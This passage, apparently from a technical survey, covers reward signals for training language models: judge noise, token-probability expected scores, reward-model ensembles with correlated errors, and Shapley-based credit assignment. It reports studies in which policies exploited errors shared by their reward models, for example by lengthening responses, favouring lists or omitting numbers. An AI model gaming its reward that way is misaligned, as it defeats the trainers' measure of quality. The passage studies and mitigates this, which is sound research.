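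Much of this improvement comes from breaking ties. The benchmark counts a tie for first place as a failure, and whole-number scores often tie. Ties fell from 20.4% of examples with one call to 4.5% with eight. Subtracting ties from all failures shows that outright wrong choices rose from 7.9% to 14.0%. If every tie were between the right response and one other, breaking ties at random would give an accuracy of about 82% with one call and 84% with eight. Ties also do less harm in training than on this benchmark, because tied responses get equal advantages in that update.

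Even with averaging, accuracy stayed low on some tasks. On examples that test whether a response follows precise formatting instructions, it rose from 34.0% to only 44.7%. Adding one sentence to the judge's prompt that named the most important criterion for the type of task was cheaper, and it raised overall accuracy by 3.0 points with one call and by 2.1 points with eight. The standard deviation of repeated scores stayed at about 0.3, so the added sentence seems to have helped by moving the expected scores of good and bad responses further apart.

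Yagubyan estimated how many votes a judge needs before its majority verdict settles. In 86.6% of cases, a single vote matched the majority of 50. It took three votes to reach 90% and eleven to reach 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. Adding votes helps slowly when a judge picks one answer only slightly more often than the other. If it picks one answer 55% of the time, the majority of eleven votes will go to that answer only about 63% of the time.

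These figures measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, which may be wrong. The two judges' fifty-vote majorities disagreed on 7 of the 29 questions, and more votes would probably not have settled most of those disagreements. Panels of different judges address errors in a single judge's usual verdict.

### Reading the expected score directly

A judge draws its score from a set of token probabilities, which some software makes available. If p(k) is the probability of score k, the expected score is

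Σ k · p(k)

If a judge assigns 70% probability to a score of 7 and 30% to 8, its expected score is 7.3. For a judge that writes its score immediately, the token probabilities from one call therefore give the value that the mean of many sampled scores would approach. A score of 10 needs care because it may consist of two tokens.

Wang and colleagues compared this mean with the mode, the single most probable score, on two benchmarks of human preferences. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time without explanation, accuracy on the first RewardBench was 88.0% with the mean and 84.0% with the mode. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 79.3% and 72.2%.

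Most of this advantage also comes from ties. The mode gave both responses the same score in 17% of GPT-4o's comparisons and 35% of Llama's, and each tie counted as half a correct choice. In those comparisons, the mean chose correctly 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. This added 3.7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 6.7 for Llama, nearly the whole difference between the mean and the mode.

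For a judge that reasons first, reading the probabilities removes only part of the noise. The variance of its score has two components:

variance of the score = average variance given the reasoning + variance of the expected score between lines of reasoning

Reading the score probabilities removes the noise from sampling a score, but not the noise from sampling an explanation. Suppose half of a judge's explanations mention an error and lead to a score of 3, while the other half omit it and lead to 8. The judge puts nearly all its probability on one score after either explanation, so the expected score is still about 3 or about 8, with a variance of 6.25. Averaging the expected scores from four sampled explanations reduces the variance to about 1.56. Wang and colleagues found that, for judges that assign scores, dropping the explanation, which also takes less computation, improved accuracy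 in 30 of 40 comparisons using the mean.

Even a judge that scores without writing an explanation may put almost all its probability on one score. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) reports this for a model rating summaries from 1 to 5. The paper's remedy was to flatten the distribution by dividing the logits, the numbers from which a model computes its token probabilities, by 10. Odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of a 5 over a 4 would then become about 2 to 1, and the expected score would fall from 4.999 to 4.67. Flattening makes slight preferences visible, but the expected score is no longer the average that repeated calls would give. Without flattening, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation could make a difference of a thousandth of a point count as much as a full point.

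The policies described earlier that learned to exploit their judges trained on expected scores of this kind, which still contain persistent error.

### Repeated scoring during training

Patel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with 1, 8, 16 and 32 judge calls per response. Their baseline was MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward. On AlpacaEval, the model trained with MaxRL had a win rate against the untrained model of 53.2% with one call and 54.6% with 16, and the rate fell slightly with 32. ODRPO, their method of normalizing each score threshold separately, reached 57.2% with one call in its best version and 59.8% with 32. They conclude that ODRPO with one call does better than the baseline with 16.

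The runs don't settle how much repeated scoring helps. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model, so the baseline's gain from training rose by nearly half, from 3.2 to 4.6 points. But the standard error of each win rate is about 1.8 points, which is larger than the 1.4-point difference. Patel and colleagues give no error bars for these runs and don't report repeating them with different random seeds. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* did repeat its runs, and the standard deviation within a setting was mostly 0.2 to 2 points, but 7 in one case. The apparent gain at 16 calls and the dip at 32 could both be due to chance.

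The calls were also combined by taking the mode, which can hide differences between responses. Suppose the judge scores a response 1 if it flags a rule violation and 9 otherwise, and it flags response X on 40% of calls and response Y on 5%. The mean scores are 5.8 and 8.6, but the mode of many calls is 9 for both.

The judge in these runs also wrote its score without reasoning first, so a single call at temperature 0 would usually have returned the same score as the mode of many calls. The 32-call run therefore mostly compares a randomly sampled score with the judge's most probable one, and provides little evidence about the effect of averaging. A better test would use the mean of sixteen calls, or the expected score from the token probabilities, and repeat the run with several seeds.

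In theory, repeated scoring should help moderately. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.5, judge noise raises the variance of the gradient by about two thirds. Removing all of that noise would help about as much as sampling 13 responses per prompt instead of 8.

More consistent judges don't always train better policies. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared judges that gave only a verdict with judges that explained the verdict before or after giving it. The verdict-only judges agreed with themselves most often across five repeated calls, but they produced the best policy in only 3 of 16 comparisons, while judges that explained afterwards produced it in 12. Many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Zheng and colleagues found something similar with travel plans for eight people. Scoring with a fixed rubric reduced the variance due to presentation from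 1.57 to 0.82, but the policy trained with the rubric scored 6.31 for how well its plans served the group, compared with 6.50 for the policy trained on the judge's overall score.

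## What do reward ensembles and judge panels remove, and what do they leave?

Averaging the scores of several reward models or judges removes the errors unique to each scorer and leaves the errors they share. In one measurement, nine language-model judges shared so many errors that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. In training experiments, ensembles of reward models have usually reduced reward hacking, but policies still learned to exploit errors that every member shared.

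### Scorers with correlated errors

Suppose k scorers rate the same response. Each has a persistent error with variance τ², and the errors of any two scorers have correlation ρ. The sum of the errors contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, so its variance is kτ² + k(k − 1)ρτ². Dividing by k² gives the error variance of the mean score:

τ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Adding scorers shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't affect the first, so the error variance levels off at ρτ². The *effective number* of scorers is the number of independent scorers that would give the same variance:

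k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

However many scorers the trainer adds, this number stays below 1/ρ. The table gives the error variance for τ² = 1.

| Scorers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.44 | Effective number at ρ = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 2.3 |

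*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) derives the same formula and connects it to optimization. If the errors are Gaussian, the largest error among K responses is about √(2v ln K), where v is the error variance of the mean score. When the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.44, averaging nine judges halves v, which offsets a doubling of ln K. The largest error in the nine-judge mean among a million responses would therefore be about the same as the largest error in one judge's score among a thousand.

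The Gaussian model of a KL-penalized policy gives a similar result. With s = τ = 1 and a divergence of 2, the true gain is 1.41 with one scorer and 2.00 with exact rewards. With nine scorers and ρ = 0.44, the gain is 1.63, and adding more scorers at the same ρ cannot raise it above 1.67.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

The value of 0.44 is the average correlation between two judges' mistakes in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which Gupta and Joshi cite in their survey. Nine models from seven families chose the better response in 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, and the correlation between their mistakes gives an effective number of 1.99. On three datasets about inference between sentences, where the majority opinion of 100 people counted as the right answer, the effective number was between 2.2 and 2.5.

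The panel's majority vote was right on 92.7% of the RewardBench pairs. In Kohli's simulation, nine independent judges with the same individual error rates reached 99.5%. The best single judge reached 95.5%, and weighting the votes by each judge's measured accuracy didn't improve on the plain majority. But identifying the best judge requires labelled examples. On one of the inference datasets, the panel's accuracy of 72.0% was about 4.5 points above the nine judges' average, so a panel at least protects against picking a poor judge.

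Choosing judges from different developers helped little. On the same dataset, correlations averaged about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

These correlations are only a rough guide to ρ in training. They describe right-or-wrong verdicts, and judges can be wrong together because some items are hard. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them and found that difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on that dataset. But people and models may find different items hard. Training also depends on scores for several responses to one prompt, which Kohli didn't measure. Afrin and Shihab tested reward models on such responses, and a set of four models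 had an effective number of about 1.5, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56.

### Mean, minimum and penalties for disagreement

The simplest way to combine scores is to take their mean. Conservative rules give a lower reward when the scorers disagree. One takes the minimum score, and others take the mean and subtract λ times the variance or standard deviation. The table applies these rules to invented scores from four reward models.

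| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9, 9, 9, 3 | 7.50 | 3 | 4.13 | 4.90 |
| Q | 8, 7, 7, 5 | 6.75 | 5 | 6.16 | 5.66 |
| R | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.00 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

P scores highest under the mean, Q under the variance penalty, and R under the other two rules. The mean rewards a bad response if the fourth reward model's low score for P reflects a real flaw that the other models missed, but if that score is wrong, the conservative rules reject the best response.

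The variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores. If the same scores ran from 0 to 100, the means would be ten times as large and the variances a hundred times as large, so λ = 0.5 would favour R instead of Q. The standard-deviation rule doesn't have this problem, and there is a worst-case argument for it from robust optimization.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula covers the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty:

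−b · log(average of exp(−score/b))

This formula gives a value close to the mean when b is large, close to the minimum when b is small, and roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2b in between. With b = 1, it gives 4.38 for P, 6.11 for Q and 6 for R, so it favours Q, as the variance penalty does. The formula never falls below the lowest score, but the variance penalty can. With λ = 1, the penalty would give P a reward of 0.75, although no reward model scored P below 3. Hahami and colleagues also point out that five members estimate the variance poorly, with a relative error of about 71%.

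Reward models need a common zero point before their minimum or median is meaningful. Training on comparisons only determines the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so each model can add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for that prompt. The group baseline removes these constants from the ensemble's mean. But if one model's constant is −5, the minimum may always be that model's score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

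### The founding experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and 46,000 prompts. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples.

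All three ensemble rules (mean, minimum and variance penalty) beat single reward models in best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500. They improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, the gold score eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean, but not when it used either of the more conservative rules, the minimum and the variance penalty.

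With PPO, the conservative rules reduced the fall but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without notably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. Four members did better than three, but a fifth usually added little, roughly as the formula predicts when ρ is well above zero.

The five members shared a pretrained model and a set of labels, so averaging them could only remove errors due to the fine-tuning seed. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether more varied members would do better. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary validation data, but two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed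 more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds did better than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed. On a summarization task with best-of-n sampling and the largest models, the win rate over the starting policy was 85.3% for the average single model, 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 90% for one that varied the pretraining seed. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, they again found an advantage for ensembles, but also more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

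Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds left errors that policies exploited, because every member rewarded the same habits. The share of assistant responses written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more text from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

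The two studies also disagree about conservative rules. Coste and colleagues found that taking the minimum worked well, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that it did worse than the alternatives and that the mean was usually the best or close to it. This may be because Coste and colleagues' label errors were random flips. The ensemble members probably fitted these errors somewhat differently, so their disagreement was a useful warning. Human preferences have consistent tendencies, such as slightly favoring longer summaries, and every member can learn those in the same way.

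### Cheaper ensembles and training with panels

Later work first tried to make ensembles more efficient. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave one reward model three output layers and used the lowest of their scores. Policies trained on this score with PPO matched the gold score of policies trained with three separate reward models, using less memory and time. The three layers take the same internal representation as input, so they would also share any error in it.

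Weight averaging takes even less compute during policy training. It averages the parameters of several reward models into one, so only one model has to run, but that model provides no measure of disagreement. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared weight averaging with taking the mean of an ensemble's rewards over four rounds of collecting preferences and retraining. Neither method clearly beat using only the latest reward model, even with eight seeds. Training one reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked better. Ensembles came close to that result when Wolf and colleagues increased the reward models from 70 to 160 million parameters. Those are very small models, and the ensemble members came from different rounds, so the comparison doesn't rule out larger gains from an ensemble trained on all the data.

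Trainers have also begun to use several language-model judges during training. *EvoLM* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics and uses them to reward a policy. Training the rubric writer with five small judges instead of one produced policies of about the same quality, but the rubrics worked better with judges not used in training. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judges as sources of rubric-based rewards in medicine and science, and found that the choice of judge alone substantially changed the quality of the policy. It also proposes an ensemble that uses token probabilities to give more weight to confident judges. This weighting may not help when judges share a mistake, because they may all be confident about it. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey of work up to September 2026, nobody had yet tested methods that correct for correlated judges in reinforcement learning.

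The case for ensembles has become more modest over these three years. They still help against errors that come from the seed or from one unusual judge, but collecting more preference data or choosing a better scorer can help as much or more.

### What disagreement leaves out

Disagreement between scorers doesn't measure the errors they share, so conservative rules that use disagreement as a measure of error miss those errors. Suppose each of k scorers has an error equal to a shared part c plus an independent part u. The error variance of their mean score is Var(c) + Var(u)/k, while the average variance between the scorers is Var(u) · (k − 1)/k, which doesn't depend on c.

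Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can find c, so a panel needs an outside standard just as a single judge does.

The problem is worst far from the training data. Suppose five reward models learn from responses of 100 to 200 words, among which longer ones are slightly better. Each model learns to add between 0.009 and 0.011 points per extra word. If they extrapolate in a straight line, they score a 1,000-word response between 7.2 and 8.8 points above a 200-word one. These scores are close together, so subtracting their standard deviation removes less than a point, even if the extra 800 words are worthless. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute their ensembles' failures to this kind of shared extrapolation.

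When ensemble members disagree, conservative rules such as taking the minimum score favour typical responses. Reward models tend to agree about responses like those in their training data and disagree about unusual ones, whether good or bad. For example, the scores of five reward models might have a standard deviation of 0.5 for a conventional answer and 2 for an original one. With Gaussian errors, the minimum of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean, so the original answer would need a mean score about 1.7 points higher to receive the same reward. With nine reward models, it would need a mean score about 2.2 points higher, so adding members makes the minimum rule more conservative.

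Coste and colleagues' measurements fit this account. With flipped labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximized the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The penalty kept the policy to responses the reward models agreed on. This limits some reward hacking but can also keep the policy away from good but unusual answers.

Staying close to familiar responses may also cause problems in later training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied policies trained first on fixed preference data and then online. Stronger conservatism in the first stage made reward hacking worse in the second. That conservatism came from a penalty on leaving the reference policy, so the result applies only indirectly to ensemble rules.

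Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for combining the scores of five reward models and found little difference between them. They used each rule to choose one of 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems. The mean chose a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, while the minimum, a variance-penalty rule and a rule based on error correlations each did so for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Using all five models instead of one raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points on average, so using an ensemble mattered more than the choice of combination rule. The answers came from a weak model that was correct on only 3% of attempts, so a stronger policy might give a different result.

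### One large scorer or several small ones

The formula also shows when it is better to use the same compute for one larger scorer. A larger scorer that takes as much compute as k small ones has a lower error variance than their average if its variance is below τ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). With nine small scorers and ρ = 0.44, that threshold is about half the error variance of a single small scorer. If the larger scorer's variance is below 44% of a small scorer's, no number of small scorers can match it. With ρ = 0.1, the threshold for nine small scorers falls to 20%.

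A larger scorer can also avoid errors that small ones share. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best results on a chat benchmark and about 3% higher accuracy on competition mathematics, though code results hardly changed. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model raised its reward by writing longer responses, while response length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. Running ten of the small models would take about as much compute as running the largest, but they would probably share the preference for length, as the models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles did. *Nemotron-Cascade* didn't test such an ensemble.

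For judges that check explicit criteria, size seems to matter less. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter judge trained policies about as good as those trained with a 235-billion-parameter judge or a leading proprietary one. The gaps between a scorer's scores matter as well as their accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that a perfectly accurate reward model trained a worse policy than less accurate ones when its scores for different responses were too close together.

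Ensembles also take more compute to train. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about 32 GPU-hours to train and the policy about 192. Training four more reward models would therefore add 128 GPU-hours, a 57% increase, before counting the extra compute needed to score every response five times. Coste and colleagues argued that an ensemble takes less compute than a larger reward model, because the larger one requires a larger pretrained model. That argument is weaker now that developers can download pretrained models in many sizes.

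To make the comparison for a particular task, a trainer has to estimate τ² and ρ by checking scores of the policy's own responses against an outside standard. In Kohli's data, about 200 items were enough for a stable effective number. But errors in the standard look like errors shared by all the scorers. If τ² = 1 and ρ = 0.3, a standard whose errors are independent of the scorers' errors and have a variance of 0.5 makes ρ appear to be 0.53. The trainer would conclude that a panel of any size is worth at most 1.9 independent scorers, when the true limit is 3.3.

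Afrin and Shihab show that a second standard solves this if its errors are independent of the first one's. The trainer measures each scorer's errors against both standards and computes the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which removes the standards' own noise. Suitable pairs of standards are hard to find for open-ended tasks. The two reward models that Afrin and Shihab tried as standards had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

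## How accurate are sampled attributions when they serve as rewards?

With the number of samples that is practical during training, a sampled attribution only roughly estimates how much credit one span of a response should get. The sampling error averages to zero, so, like judge noise that is redrawn for each score, it slows training without changing the average update. Two persistent errors matter more. A span's own credit can favour a choice that lowers the reward of the whole response, and the attribution often relies on scores for text with gaps, which the reward model was not trained on.

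Trainers divide the reward among the spans of a response to reduce variance. If every token receives the reward of the whole response, the update is correct on average, but the update for each span also depends on how well all the other spans turned out. Suppose ten spans contribute independently to the reward, each with a variance of 0.1. The reward then has a variance of 1, and each span accounts for only a tenth of that variance. Most spans may contribute even less. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimated a model's chance of solving a mathematics problem before and after each step of its solution, and found that most steps hardly changed it.

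### The Shapley value of three spans

Let v(S) be the score of a response that keeps only the spans in the set S. With N spans, the Shapley value of span i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the spans in S come before i, and the second is what i adds to them.

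Suppose a response consists of an answer A, a justification B and an irrelevant aside C. The reward model gives 0 to an empty response, 0.4 to A alone, 0.2 to B alone, 0 to C alone, 0.9 to A and B, 0.3 to A and C, 0.1 to B and C, and 0.7 to the full response. The table lists how much each span adds to the reward for each order in which the spans can be added.

| Order | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
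| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| A, C, B | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| B, A, C | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| B, C, A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| C, A, B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C, B, A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The aside gets negative credit, although the response as a whole has a positive score.

### Sampling the orders

Calculating exact Shapley values requires scoring every subset of spans, which is impractical for long responses. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, proposed averaging contributions over randomly drawn orders instead. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) points out that each intermediate score in an order is used for two neighbouring spans, so one order of N spans requires N + 1 scores. The estimate is unbiased, and its error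 shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of orders sampled.

*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) added limits on the error. If every contribution lies between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error of ε or more to at most 2 · exp(−nε²/2) with n sampled orders. Estimating a span's value to within 0.1 with 95% confidence therefore requires about 740 orders. The empty and full responses appear in every order and need scoring only once, so with twenty spans each order takes 19 new scores. That makes about 14,000 reward-model calls for one response and about 112,000 for a group of eight.

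This is a worst-case guarantee, and typical errors are smaller. In the example, A's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.14, so about eight orders would give the same accuracy. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would take about 96.

Training uses far fewer samples than the guarantee requires. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) trained agents on small artificial tasks with one or 16 sampled coalitions per episode, and used 4,096 only to plot the attributions. Such small samples can work because the errors average out over many updates.

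### Errors that cancel within a response

Every row of the table adds up to 0.7. In any order, each intermediate score is added in one span's gain and subtracted in the next, so only the scores of the full and empty responses affect the total. The order A, B, C gives B 0.2 too much and A and C 0.1 too little each. Sampling noise therefore moves credit between spans without changing the response's total reward. It also doesn't change the group's mean and standard deviation if GRPO computes them from those totals. A noisy judge's errors on the partial responses cancel in the same way, but its error on the full response does not.

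*Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on sampling methods, proves that if the score is a sum of separate scores for separate groups of spans, even a single random ordering of the spans gives each group exactly its own total. Noise can then move credit only between spans in the same group. If no spans interact, one ordering gives the exact Shapley values.

Other estimators don't guarantee that the credits add up exactly to the total. The standard Monte Carlo approach, as *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) describes it, estimates each span's value from its own sample of subsets, so the credits match the total only on average. If twenty spans have independent errors with a variance of 0.01 each, the error in their sum has a variance of 0.2.

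Li and colleagues' estimator makes larger errors in the total credit. It draws a set of actions to replace, measures how much the outcome changes, and uses that change, with a positive or negative weight, to update every action's credit. In the basic version, the weights add up to zero unless the set contains every action. For an episode of 100 actions, about one draw in 290 contains them all. The credits from that draw add up to about 290 times the right total, while the credits from any other draw add up to zero.

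KernelSHAP fits a weighted regression to scores for random subsets of the spans. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) compares it with permutation sampling. KernelSHAP's usual form forces the credits to add up to the total. For an unbiased estimator that doesn't do this, a trainer can divide the difference between the total and the sum of the credits equally among the spans. This adds no bias because the difference is zero on average.

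### SCAR

*SCAR* (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards; Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Shapley-style credit to train language models with a reward model. The method splits short responses into tokens, medium-length ones into grammatical phrases, and long ones into sentences. To score a subset of these parts, it replaces the others with blank spaces. The language model receives each part's credit as a reward at the end of that part. The credits made up all of the reward in one of the three tasks and 80% in the other two, where the remaining 20% came at the end of the response.

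SCAR replaces Shapley values with *Owen values*, which need only about N² scores for N parts. A parser arranges the parts in nested groups. To compute one part's credit, the method tries different subsets of that part's own group but includes or excludes other groups whole. As Cao and colleagues describe it, the calculation doesn't sample anything, so any difference from the exact Shapley value is a persistent error.

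The table compares SCAR with giving the whole reward at the end. It covers three models trained with PPO, using five random seeds for each method.

| Task | Policy | Test reward, reward at end | Test reward, SCAR | SCAR's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 9.27 | not measured |
| Summaries of forum posts | Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 4.35 | 61.2% |
| Helpful answers | OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 7.31 | 56.3% |

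The rewards come from the models used in training, so they include any errors that the policies learned to exploit. The win rates are better evidence because they come from separate language models, which judged about 1,000 pairs of responses per task. That gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so both win rates are clearly above 50%. SCAR also beat a method that divides the reward according to the reward model's attention weights, with win rates of 60.3% and 54.9%.

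For summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours with token-level credit and 7 with phrase-level credit. The two methods reached similar rewards, though each was run only once.

### Credit that depends on later text

Cao and colleagues argue that SCAR leaves the best policy unchanged because the credits for any complete response add up to its original reward, so every policy keeps the same expected total. This is correct, and it would also hold for permutation sampling, since a sampled order preserves the total too. But the proof concerns the objective, which PPO's updates may not follow.

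Cao and colleagues present the method as a case of *potential-based shaping*, a standard way to add intermediate rewards safely. The reward added at each step is Φ(text after the step) − Φ(text before the step), where Φ depends only on the text so far. Cao and colleagues don't construct such a function in their proof, and in general they can't, because the Shapley value of an early span depends on the text that comes later.

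This matters because PPO updates each token using only the rewards that arrive at or after it. Ignoring earlier rewards is normally harmless because a token can't affect them, but in SCAR it can. Suppose the first span of a response scores 0.4 alone, and the policy can end with either a short conclusion that means nothing without that span or a summary that repeats the main points.

| Ending | Score of ending alone | Score of full response | Credit for first span | Credit for ending |
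|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short conclusion | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Repetitive summary | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The response is better with the short conclusion, but the summary receives more credit for its own tokens, so PPO's update favours the summary. Giving 20% of the reward at the end doesn't fix this, because the conclusion then receives 0.44 and the summary 0.56. More samples wouldn't help either, because these are exact Shapley values. In general, this error favours spans that score well in isolation. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the benefits outweighed this error on their tasks, but they didn't measure the error.

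Adding the spans only in the order they appear in the text would avoid the problem. The short conclusion would then earn 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the summary 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) give the general condition in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*. Subtracting a term from the reward doesn't bias an agent's average update if the term's expected value doesn't depend on the agent's own output. PPO breaks this condition because it in effect subtracts the first span's credit from the ending's reward, and that credit depends on the ending.

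Li and colleagues redraw omitted actions from the policy instead of deleting them. This can change the average gradient when each action is updated with its own credit, although they state that it does not. Suppose an agent takes two actions, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward equals the second action. If the second action is 1, its correct credit is +0.5, the reward of 1 minus the average of 0.5. Redrawing the first action changes it half the time, and if that changes the situation in which the agent takes the second action, the procedure redraws the second action too. Replacing the first action alone then lowers the expected reward by 0.25. This gives 0.125 of the credit to the first action, which had no effect on the reward. The second action gets only 0.375, so its update has the right sign but is three quarters of the right size.

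### Dividing reward across candidates

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ShapE-GRPO*, object to token-level Shapley values for a related reason. The Shapley value treats its players as an unordered set, but the meaning of a sentence depends on the order of its words. They instead apply Shapley values to responses that offer several candidates, such as a list of films, where the user's benefit depends on the best candidate and not on the order of the list.

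The reward for the whole list is the highest candidate score, which makes the exact Shapley values easy to compute. Sort the K candidates from best to worst, with scores r₁ to r_K, and set the next score to 0. The jth candidate then receives

K · Σ (r_k − r_{k+1}) / k, summed over k from j to K

The factor K keeps the rewards on the same scale as the original reward. For ratings of 5, 4 and 3, the candidates receive 7.5, 4.5 and 3, which average 5. GRPO would give all three a 5. Reasoning outside the candidates still receives the reward for the whole list. This method has no sampling error, but noise in the candidates' scores can still bias the rewards, because the maximum of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

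Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three kinds of task, including film recommendation with and without the user's viewing history. They also tested a winner-takes-all rule that rewards only the best candidate.

| Task | GRPO | Winner takes all | ShapE-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, judged from 0 to 1 | 0.658 | 0.642 | 0.672 |
| Data-science code, share solved | 0.465 | 0.418 | 0.510 |
| Film ratings, with history | 3.710 | 3.550 | 4.141 |
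| Film ratings, without history | 3.627 | 2.497 | 3.821 |

With viewing history, ShapE-GRPO levelled off after about 160 steps and GRPO after about 240. GRPO's test scores varied widely between checkpoints, so the size of the gap may depend on the checkpoint.

Treating the candidates as a set doesn't remove the bias from using only a span's own credit. Ai and colleagues motivate the method with travel suggestions, where a list of three national parks is worse than a more varied list. Suppose the first suggestion is a park that 60% of users like. The second could be another park that 55% like, all of whom also like the first, or a factory tour that 20% like, none of whom like the first. The list with the tour satisfies 80% of users, and the list with two parks satisfies 60%. But the second park splits the credit for 55% of users with the first, so its Shapley value is 0.275, while the tour's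 is 0.2. The update for the second suggestion would therefore favour the redundant park. GRPO's shared reward is noisier, but on average it favours the tour.

### How much noise an estimated contribution adds

Ben-Gal and Tong measured how noise in an estimated contribution affects the gradient. In their system, three agents built on Llama-3.2-3B each answer a grade-school mathematics problem, a router picks one answer, and only that answer gets a grade. The simplest rule gives every agent that grade as its reward. The alternative rewards each agent for its contribution, which is how much the expected reward would fall if the router could choose only among the other agents.

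The variance of an agent's gradient can be split into three terms. The first is the same whichever baseline is subtracted. The second grows with the distance between the chosen baseline and the best one. The third is the average of ζ² · ‖∇ log π‖², where ζ is the noise in the estimated signal. A judge's noise adds variance of the same form.

The estimate must include scores for answers that the router didn't pick. Each score starts as a prediction. When the router picks an answer, the estimate adds the prediction's error divided by the probability of that pick. This makes the estimate right on average, but for a prediction error e and a probability p, the correction has a variance of e² · (1/p − 1). That is 2e² if the router picks an agent's answer a third of the time and 49e² if it does so 2% of the time.

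The measurements show the effect. The table gives the mean squared size of an agent's update, relative to the shared reward.

| Signal | After 25 updates | After 150 updates |
|---|---|---|
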